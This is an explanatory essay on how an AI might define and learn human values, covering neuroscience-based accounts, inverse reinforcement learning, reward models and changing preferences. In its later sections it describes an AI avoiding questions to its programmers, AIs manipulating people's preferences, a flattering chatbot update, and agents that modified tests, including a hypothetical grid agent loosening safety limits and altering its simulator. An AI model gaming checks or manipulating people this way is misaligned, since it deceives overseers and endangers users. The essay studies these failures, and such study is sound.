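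Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis", but the idea that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the brain has innate modules. If they are right, an AI might find some of the same evaluative mechanisms in everyone, whereas on Byrnes's view it would have to decode each person's concepts separately.

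According to Byrnes, a concept becomes appealing when the brain credits it for a reward. As a first approximation, the credit goes to whatever thought is active at the time, so someone who wins a prize might credit either their hard work or their lucky underwear. Brains have some built-in biases about what to credit. For example, rats readily learn that a sound predicts a shock or that a taste predicts nausea, but not that a sound predicts nausea or a taste predicts a shock. Even so, a definition based directly on these associations would count the lucky underwear among the person's values. The AI could exclude it only with an error model, which is an assumption about which associations are mistakes.

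### Preferences about thoughts

Byrnes holds that preferences attach to thoughts, which for him include plans, memories and perceptions as well as ideas about outcomes. The brain cannot represent the whole world at once, so it evaluates whatever combination of learned concepts is currently active. That combination may describe an action, so someone may like the thought of finishing a crossword without help, even though the completed grid would look the same if they had looked up the answers.

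One outcome can therefore appeal to a person under one description and not under another. Byrnes imagines a choice between five lovely plates, the same five with ten ugly ones added, and five ordinary plates. Some people might choose the 15 plates over the five lovely ones because they get more plates. They might then choose the five ordinary plates over the 15 because the average quality is higher, and the five lovely plates over the ordinary ones for the same reason. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three prizes fits them. Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment, although psychologists have studied similar choices.

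A learned preference can also differ from a forecast of reward. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows that it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved. This helps to explain how someone could refuse an electrode today but fight to keep it after an hour of use, since using it would attach strong feelings to a concept that had carried few before.

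Byrnes also argues that people cannot like something they have no concept of, even if they would enjoy it once they encountered it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, instead defines a person's value for an outcome by how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. An AI that can create new kinds of outcome needs some rule like this, because people's brains do not yet contain judgements of those outcomes. But the AI must then predict how a person would judge something they have not encountered, and that judgement may depend on how they encounter it.

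### Combining partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has tried to turn these scattered and inconsistent attitudes into a single utility function. He starts from "partial preferences", which are comparisons within a person's mental model between situations that differ in only one respect. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is one example.

Armstrong openly says that treating these comparisons as preferences is an assumption the designers choose. The assumption concerns the brain's internal workings, so the proof that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's values does not apply to it. For comparisons the person has never made, the AI works out how they would answer short hypothetical questions that do not put them in an unusual state of mind.

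The AI then weights each partial preference by its strength, extends it to cover all possible outcomes, and adds up the results. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights of the others. The procedure filters out errors of fact. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect to be happy and respected, the AI counts the desire for happiness and respect, and discourages the relationship if it would bring neither. But a bigoted person will get a bigoted utility function, except where the bigotry depends on a factual mistake.

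Armstrong's early version, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, uses the example of a person who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. In simplified notation:

score(option) = Σ over preferences *p* of *W*(*p*) × *S*(*p*, option)

*W*(*p*) = *w*(*p*) + Σ over higher-order preferences *q* of *w*(*q*) × *e*(*q*, *p*), or 0 if this sum is negative

Here *S* measures, from 0 to 1, how well an option satisfies a preference, and *w* is a preference's original weight. The endorsement *e* is positive if the higher-order preference supports the other preference and negative if it opposes it.

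Suppose a person's original weights are 0.8 for bacon and 0.4 for slimness. The person thinks short-term pleasures should count for less, which gives bacon an endorsement of −1. If this higher-order preference has a weight of 0.3, it reduces bacon's weight from 0.8 to 0.5. Eating bacon only on Sundays then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.57.

| Option | Satisfies bacon | Satisfies slimness | Score without the higher-order preference | Score if its weight is 0.3 | Score if its weight is 0.7 |
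|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 1 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bacon on Sundays | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | **0.57** | 0.37 |
| No bacon | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

The person's liking for bacon and desire to be slim stay the same in all three cases, but a different option ranks highest in each. Eating bacon daily ranks highest if the higher-order preference has a weight below 0.16, eating it on Sundays ranks highest between 0.16 and 0.64, and eating none ranks highest above 0.64. The result therefore depends on measuring the strength of very different attitudes on a common scale.

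An adjusted weight cannot fall below zero, so a wish to stop worrying about one's figure can cancel the desire to be slim without creating a desire to be fat. If higher-order preferences refer to one another, Armstrong applies them in every possible order and averages the results. He admits that such choices are somewhat arbitrary. He wants the method to be "adequate" rather than elegant, meaning that it avoids disasters and gives strong preferences a strong influence.

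### What would maximise these definitions

If an AI's goal were to surround people with things that carry positive affect, it could change which concepts carry it. For example, it could make the thought of a bare room as appealing as the thought of home, and then provide bare rooms. Sotala anticipates this and proposes that the AI judge its actions by the person's existing values. If rewriting the person's brain conflicts with those values, the AI must not do it.

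This restriction is sensible, but it is less reliable if preferences attach to thoughts. Someone might reject "rewriting my brain" but welcome "learning to enjoy what I have", even if both phrases describe the same operation. An AI with full information could predict which description the person would approve.

The AI could also change people gradually. Sotala notes that the order in which people consider moral dilemmas may affect their conclusions, since settling one dilemma can weaken an intuition that matters to the next. He suggests that an AI might nudge people towards the values that are easiest to fulfil, provided that their current values endorse the nudging. A person might approve of every nudge and end up wanting almost nothing, a result they would have rejected at the start.

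Armstrong's utility function describes a person at one moment, so the AI cannot raise its score by changing that person afterwards. Hibbard's fix works the same way. But the AI may be able to influence the weights while it is still working them out. Armstrong adds liposuction to his example, which lets the person eat bacon every day and stay slim. With the higher-order preference at 0.3, this scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, compared with 0.57 for Sunday bacon.

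The person has no opinion about liposuction yet. Armstrong supposes that they will oppose it if they first hear that "lazy people can cheat" this way, but not if they first hear that "efficient people can optimise". If their opposition took 0.5 off the score, liposuction would fall to 0.4 and Sunday bacon would have the highest score. An AI seeking the highest score would therefore describe liposuction in terms of efficiency.

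To prevent this, Armstrong would count only possible futures in which the person's values develop "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. He acknowledges that an exact definition of these futures is vital and still missing.

Extending preferences to unfamiliar situations is also risky. Armstrong expects broad preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, to rule out many disasters. He also argues that an intelligent AI would notice any result that people would obviously reject. In an online discussion, a reader objected that the AI's intelligence cannot help if the method for combining preferences is wrong. The objection is good because Armstrong's argument applies only if the method already captures what people care about.

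Even if the method worked, many people might reject a machine's account of what they really want simply because it came from a machine. Armstrong has suggested that if the designers were confident that the utility function was safe, they might want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards it. That would override people's wish to make up their own minds, which is one of the preferences the method is supposed to respect.

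### The pointers problem

Even if an AI has correctly identified and weighted a concept that someone values, it still has to find what the concept refers to. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that this is the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI with human values. People care about things such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. In a formal model of a person, these are latent variables, which the model includes but the person does not observe directly.

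Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by having them rank possible worlds from pictures. A genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures barely show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person gives a low ranking when news reports show pictures of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that they want genocides to stay out of the news.

The AI has confused what the person values with their estimate of it. In Wentworth's formal model, a person chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function, calculated from their own beliefs. An AI that maximises the same expectation can succeed by exploiting errors in those beliefs. The natural fix is to use the true state of the world instead of those beliefs. This works in the genocide case, because the AI's model of the world also contains people and killings.

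The repair fails if the person values something that does not exist. Wentworth's example is the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a woman wants her grandfather's ghost to be at peace, and thinks a creaking stair means he is restless. An AI with full information knows there is no ghost. It could mend the stair, which would convince her that he is at peace, but she wants him to be at peace, not merely to believe that he is. Nothing in the AI's own model of the world corresponds to the ghost, and if the AI uses her model instead, it must rely on beliefs it knows to be false.

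The AI could look for a substitute, such as carrying out the grandfather's last wishes, but the woman's brain may not specify which substitute she would accept. If the definition lets the AI choose, mending the stair may be the easiest way to score well.

Many concepts are easier to match to the world. Trees share enough features that examining one helps to predict what others will be like, so even an AI with a very different model would probably recognise them. Armstrong suggests handling vaguer concepts through their usual associations. Someone who wants "natural" products may care about health, tradition or pollution, and the AI can consider these concerns where "natural" no longer has a clear meaning. But the associations come from ordinary experience, and a powerful AI could create situations in which they no longer hold.

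People often discover that something they value does not exist. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the problem, argues in a comment on Wentworth's essay that the AI should learn how they would want it to handle such cases, and that designers should not impose a general solution. For the woman with the ghost, this might mean working out what she would care about if she stopped believing in ghosts. This is probably the best available answer, but it relies on her idealised judgement instead of reading values from her present concepts.

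A perfect model of how she judges the world would not be enough either. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* explains that an AI using such a model to choose between options could pick a "siren world", which appeals to anyone who inspects it but is bad in ways they do not notice.

### Whether the brain contains values at all

All of these definitions assume that human values correspond to something in the brain that the AI can find. Sceptics reply that "human values" is a useful way to describe people but does not refer to any particular thing in their heads. They compare values to a mountain with several summits, which one observer might call one mountain and another might call three, and more measurements of the rock would not show which observer was right.

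Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which small changes in circumstances had large effects on behaviour. In a 1973 study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of the students who were in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those who had plenty of time. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett reported that the correlation between people's traits or past behaviour and their behaviour in a new situation is at most about 0.3.

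These results are a bigger problem for definitions based on behaviour than for those based on the brain. A student who hurried past may have valued helping and felt guilty afterwards, and an AI that could read the student's brain might detect this. Sceptics have a better argument when someone has no preference between tea and coffee until asked. The mental model that determines the person's choice may then depend on the wording of the question, so a scan beforehand would not have found it.

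Armstrong replies that the person's general tastes and their preferences about how to make choices would narrow down the answer. He also doubts that it matters much if different models of the mind lead to somewhat different utility functions, as long as none is dramatically wrong. He says that his method constructs a utility function from the materials in a person's brain, and he does not claim that it discovers their true values.

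A more modest response gives up on a complete utility function. Almost everyone objects to being injured without warning or to losing someone they love, and an AI could respect these objections without a theory of human values. But the AI would then have only a list of things to avoid, and would need another source for its goals.

Armstrong's reply is reasonable for ordinary choices, where several constructions may give much the same answer, but it is harder to accept for an AI with full information. If no further fact about the brain makes one construction correct, the AI cannot learn that its designers picked a bad one. There is also little reason to expect the constructions to give similar answers about outcomes that only a powerful AI could bring about, since no one's mental models developed to deal with such outcomes.

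## Inferring values from everything a person would do

A definition based on the brain's concepts has to specify which of the brain's workings count as values. Inferring values from behaviour seems to avoid this problem. People act to get what they want, so an AI could look for the goal that best explains everything a person does, without a theory of how the brain represents that goal.

The standard method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers a reward function. The "reward" is a quantity in a model of the person's goals and need not match any signal in the brain.

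Researchers have used the method to study animals and to teach machines tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can score. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how accurate the inferred goal must be depends on its use. A machine that copies a skilled driver only needs an inferred goal that produces good driving, but an AI that is supposed to serve the driver's values needs one that matches what the driver really wants.

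### From actions to goals

To work backwards from behaviour, the AI needs an assumption about how someone with a given reward function would act. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best option. A common alternative is that they choose better options more often, but make random mistakes:

P(action) = e^(β × *Q*(action)) / Σ over all available actions *b* of e^(β × *Q*(*b*))

Here *Q* is the total future reward the person can expect after taking an action, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. Suppose a woman often chooses between cake and salad, and takes the cake 73% of the time. The AI infers that she prefers cake, by about 1 unit of reward if β is 1 and about half a unit if β is 2.

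But she may want the salad and give in to temptation. The formula allows only for random slips, and a person choosing between two options will slip at random less than half the time. So the AI mistakes a regular weakness for a preference. Human mistakes are often regular. For example, many people give too much weight to immediate rewards, or plan badly in the same way every time.

### The easy goal inference problem

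More data would not solve this problem. To show why, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the "easy goal inference problem", in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers the problem wide open even with these advantages.

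The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so researchers can't improve on it in the usual way, by making predictions more accurate. An AI that simply followed the table would imitate the person, playing chess as badly as they do and making the same mistakes with their savings. To do better on the person's behalf, the AI has to discard some of the behaviour and keep the rest. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it specifies which parts to discard.

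Simple error models can work for narrow tasks such as driving, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce, so a principled answer to what the brain optimises might well be "reproductive success", which is not what anyone wants the AI to pursue. He also thinks describing all the ways in which people fall short of their goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour in full.

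### One choice, three explanations

An AI might instead try to learn a person's goals and mistakes together. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They explain behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if the planner turns the reward function into exactly the behaviour in the table.

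Suppose the woman takes the cake. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Her choice | What an AI maximising her reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

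Watching her in more situations does not help. Suppose she chooses salad when she orders lunch a day ahead, and cake when both are in front of her. Most people would say that she wants to eat salad but lacks willpower. The rational planner still fits if the reward function gives 1 to salad when she orders ahead and 1 to cake when both are in front of her. The anti-rational planner fits if every reward changes sign, and the indifferent planner follows the table whatever the rewards are. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so even the complete table cannot rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

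An AI cannot protect itself by acting cautiously, either. Suppose it serves cake, but the woman's true rewards are −1 for cake and 1 for salad. It then falls short of the best outcome by 2, the most possible in this example. If it tosses a coin instead, it falls short by 1 on average. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the AI does, it will fall short by at least half of the worst possible amount under some reward function.

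### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists face a similar problem, because many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong tested whether this would work here. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the table with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". No pair can therefore be much simpler than the table itself.
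2. Each of the three pairs above can be built from the table with a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the table lists". These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, gives a pair that produces the same behaviour. The reversal takes only a short instruction, so the correct pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
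4. The correct pair is probably more complex than the three pairs above, because it also has to describe the person's biases.

Suppose the shortest program for the table is a million bits long and each instruction takes 100 bits. Then no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the three pairs above are at most 1,000,100 bits long. If a correct account of the woman's desires and weaknesses takes 1,050,000 bits, an AI that prefers short programs will reject it.

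The first three steps are close to a proof, but they assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has a very short name. Accounting for the program's running time does not change the result. The fourth step is only a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with an experiment in which how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of this bias for each product, but the table contains only the prices people would pay.

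This is not conclusive, because the shortest description that produces the data can contain more information than the data. The laws of physics cover what would have happened in experiments nobody performed, and they may still be the shortest description of what did happen. Similarly, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might work by simulating her desires and weaknesses.

Even so, the third step would leave the AI unable to tell her values from their opposite. Designers could rule out the opposite by assuming that people are not anti-rational, which is hardly controversial, but more plausible alternatives would remain. The woman may want salad but lack willpower, or she may want cake and order salad in advance because her colleagues can see the order. Neither explanation is obviously simpler, and the AI should choose a different lunch for her depending on which is true.

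### When the error model is slightly wrong

Designers could write an error model based on what psychologists have learned about human biases. It would inevitably contain mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct error model leads to nearly correct values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observed that the standard models were known to be wrong in most applications, but that few researchers had studied the consequences.

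*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. A score near 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated, as most pairs of reward functions are.

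| What the AI gets wrong | Error in the inferred reward function |
|---|---|
| How reliably the person chooses better options (β) | 0, if the rest of the model is right |
| How much the person discounts future rewards | No guarantee that it is below 0.5 |
| What the person's actions lead to | No guarantee that it is below 0.5 |
| Any small difference between actual and predicted behaviour | No guarantee that it is below 1 |

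The last three results hold no matter how small the AI's mistake is. The last one is easiest to see when someone is almost indifferent. Suppose the woman slightly prefers salad but has a habit of reaching for the nearer plate, which usually holds the cake. If she takes cake 50.1% of the time and the AI doesn't know about the habit, it will rank cake above salad.

This mistake would do little harm if she hardly cares. But the problem remains even if designers consider only reward functions of a fixed overall size, because a reward function can be large due to parts that cancel out and don't affect which behaviour is best, while the part that does affect it is tiny.

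The result about discounting depends on a similar cancellation. Suppose a man can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way. The AI is considering two reward functions, which differ only in that the second adds 900 for reaching the café and subtracts 1,000 for the walk home from there, one step later. If the AI assumes that he values a reward one step later at 90% of its size, the changes cancel out, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The two functions then predict the same behaviour, so the AI cannot tell them apart. If the true figure is 89%, the second function makes stopping at the café 10 units better than the first does. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than one percentage point.

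People are unlikely to value a café visit like this, which is a weakness of the result. Skalse and Abate prove what can happen in the worst case, and acknowledge that restricting the AI to plausible reward functions might avoid some of these errors. The restriction would have to be loose enough to include the person's true values. They also report some encouraging experimental evidence from Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried a range of models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

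These results show that making the error model more accurate is not enough to guarantee good values, but not that inverse reinforcement learning will usually fail. Errors that occur only with strange reward functions may be tolerable in an AI that acts on a small scale, but less so in a powerful one.

### Making people easier to satisfy

So far, the AI has treated the person's behaviour as fixed. But an AI that is still learning its goal may gain by changing the evidence, as in Yudkowsky's example of the signal. If it persuaded the woman to want only plain rice, her later choices would be evidence that she values plain rice, which is easy to provide.

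A complete table of her behaviour does not prevent this, because it includes what she would do after being persuaded. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest a test for manipulation: an AI overrides someone's preferences if it puts them in situations where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. The test works only if the AI has already found the right reward function. If the AI believes that the woman is rational and that her reward function favours rice once someone has persuaded her to like it, then her behaviour after persuasion serves that function perfectly, and the persuasion does not count as manipulation under the test.

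Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) gives a deliberately absurd example of an AI that assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The AI can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmers which is right, and it already expects them to say "cake".

If the AI asks, it will become certain that cake is right and bake one, for a score of 1. If it does not ask, it will remain uncertain and cause three deaths, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The AI therefore avoids asking. Dewey's formula permits this, because the AI can choose a future in which it learns nothing. If it could instead make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up something of value to get the answer.

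Armstrong's first repair is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". An AI that follows it cannot expect any of its actions to make a utility function more or less likely to be correct. If it is sure that the programmers will say "cake", it must already be sure that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking them.

This has to hold for every relevant fact, not just on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an AI about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it wants the other side to win. The probability that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, but the AI reverses the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

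One proposal is that the correct reward function should depend only on facts that the AI cannot influence. Suppose a child decides on a career by asking one parent. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth only 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher reward by choosing to ask the mother. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Making the reward function depend on such a fact removes the incentive to manipulate the answer, but designers still have to decide which fact determines what a person values.

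Armstrong's 2015 paper also offers a less demanding repair. Whenever the AI switches from one utility function to another, it receives a bonus or penalty that exactly cancels any gain or loss it expected from the switch, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. The drawback is that the AI does not care about its future goals until it has them. An AI that values cake now and will soon value salad would destroy every lettuce in the world to bake one more cake. It might also fail to maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

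### Whose preferences count when preferences change

These repairs assume that there is a correct answer for the AI to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences really do change. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. An AI that maximises her future satisfaction might do better by soothing her worries than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

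One example for comparing possible rules is a man called Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and rates the first step at −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI planning three or more steps ahead would favour changing him.

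Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every step of his new life at −10. Hibbard's proposal to judge the future by people's present values has the same drawback, since the AI may change people for the worse while pursuing something they used to want.

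Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all:

| Whose preferences the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person's at the end | It does so even if it has only one step |
| The person's at the start | It makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | It can still make Derek a poet |
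| The person's at each moment, but without altering how they develop | It often does nothing |
| The person's at the next moment only | It offers clickbait that damages their trust later |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly, and it can still lead people away from that set |
| Every set the person could come to have, if all of them prefer the AI's plan to inaction | It does nothing for Bob |

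No rule does well in every case. The cautious rules also prevent changes people might welcome, such as those a good teacher or therapist brings about. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics may not be enough to tell which changes are good. Bob's numbers would be the same if the AI were introducing him to a difficult subject he hated at first and later loved. Many people would approve of that, so their objection to the conspiracy theories must depend on something the numbers don't include.

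Bob's earlier and later preferences do not determine which changes are improvements, much as behaviour does not determine which actions are mistakes in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

### How people infer one another's goals

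People also infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Anyone who sees a man run after a departing bus and miss it will think he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it. This agreement would be hard to explain if Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem made it impossible to infer goals.

They reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify what counts as rational and which goals are likely. For example, people assume that others are roughly competent at getting what they want, and that someone who looks upset has probably failed. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with normative assumptions.

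Designers could state such assumptions openly and give them to the AI. Armstrong's method for combining partial preferences is one attempt to do this. A few obvious assumptions would probably remove most of the absurd reward functions, as sceptics of the theorem's practical importance think, but it is much harder to show that the remaining ones are safe. For example, both explanations for the woman's salad order are consistent with the assumption that she is roughly competent.

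People also don't always share the same assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In other experiments, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that used human judgement as its error model would have to decide whose judgement to use and when to ask for it.

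Another reply deals with outcomes that a person's behaviour gives little evidence about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that an AI can infer some values from others. Its author, Paul de Font-Reaulx, has never seen how Emmanuel Macron's cousin behaves around scorpions, but he is confident that the cousin does not want one in the bedroom. He infers this from things that almost everyone values, such as health.

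In his model, an outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would cut her risk from 40% to 10%. The vaccination changes the expected value of her flu risk from −4 to −1, a gain of 3. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, she values being vaccinated at 2. An AI using this model could work out that she wants to avoid flu, whereas one that saw only her choice might conclude that she enjoys injections. The AI using the model could also predict that she would want to avoid a new disease that nobody has yet caught.

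This is an advantage over treating each preference separately, especially for an AI that could bring about outcomes no one has experienced. But the AI still has to get the basic values right, since every other value depends on them. If it reversed the sign of all Miriam's basic values and assumed she was anti-rational, its account of her behaviour would be equally consistent.

The AI also has to decide what to do about false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they think it barely harms their health, and he leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. The complete table of the smoker's behaviour includes both what they would do after reading the medical evidence and what they would do after a year of tobacco advertising. The designers would have to tell the AI which of these entries shows what the smoker wants.

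## Training on human ratings and learned models of human judgement

An AI that infers values from behaviour has to guess which actions express what someone wants. Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by showing people several possible outputs and asking which is best. Designers can then define a good output as one that a human rater, or a model trained to predict human ratings, would score highly. Companies train chatbots in a similar way, so researchers have been able to study this definition in experiments.

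### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually compare two answers to the same question instead of giving each a mark. A reward model is a neural network, often adapted from a language model, that learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard formula, which dates from 1952. In its simplest form:

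P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here *r* is the score. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should borrow money to open a bakery. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B warns that the rent would probably exceed his revenue. If both answers start with a score of 0, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. Each time a rater picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. If 80 out of 100 raters pick B, the formula fits best when B's score is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than A's.

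For two options, this is the formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses to model random mistakes, and it has the same weakness. If 80 of the 100 raters had picked A, the praise, it would be ahead by 1.39, whether those raters knew the bakery trade or just liked the encouraging tone. The formula would treat the other 20 choices as random mistakes, even if bakers made all of them.

Developers can use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the chatbot itself to produce higher-scoring answers. They often subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how much the chatbot's answers have changed from those it gave before this training. The penalty keeps the answers similar to those used to train the reward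 model.

### Pushing the score too hard

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Testing the law on reward models is expensive because people have to rate every new batch of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

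The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected or trained for answers that the proxies scored highly, and checked those answers against the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the results fitted a simple formula:

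gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL and KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy leads the search astray. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

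Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted only as a way to stop training early and did not improve the gold score the chatbot could reach at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

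Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. A formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning also described how often the language model GPT-4 rated the trained chatbots' answers as better.

Aouad and colleagues measured how much further developers can safely optimize against a proxy when they have more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. They tested the proxies on 128 new questions, with 8,192 answers to each. The best gold score reachable with a proxy grew in line with √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight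 line. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

More data therefore helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and √(ln *M*) by only 1.4.

All these experiments treat the larger model's ratings as correct by definition. They measure how far a proxy departs from the larger model, but not whether the larger model's ratings match what people value. An answer that both models wrongly rated highly would count as a success.

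### Flattering and fooling the judge

Human raters can approve of an answer that serves them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update made the model excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A more accurate reward model would not have solved this, because it would only have predicted those ratings better. The man with the bakery plan might sincerely approve of the praise and not regret it until his rent was due.

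Ratings can also favour mistakes that are hard to see. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 faulty programs, 50 with obvious faults and 50 with hidden ones, and raters catch 90% of the obvious faults but only 20% of the hidden ones. They would approve 5 programs with obvious faults and 40 with hidden ones. Training on these ratings would make faulty programs rarer, but the remaining faults would mostly be the kind that raters miss.

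For programming and mathematics, developers can replace the human rater with an automatic check, such as tests that the code must pass. Flattery can't influence tests, but an AI may be able to change them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) cite recent reports of AI agents that modified tests to improve their results. They imagine a much more capable agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing regular simulations. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

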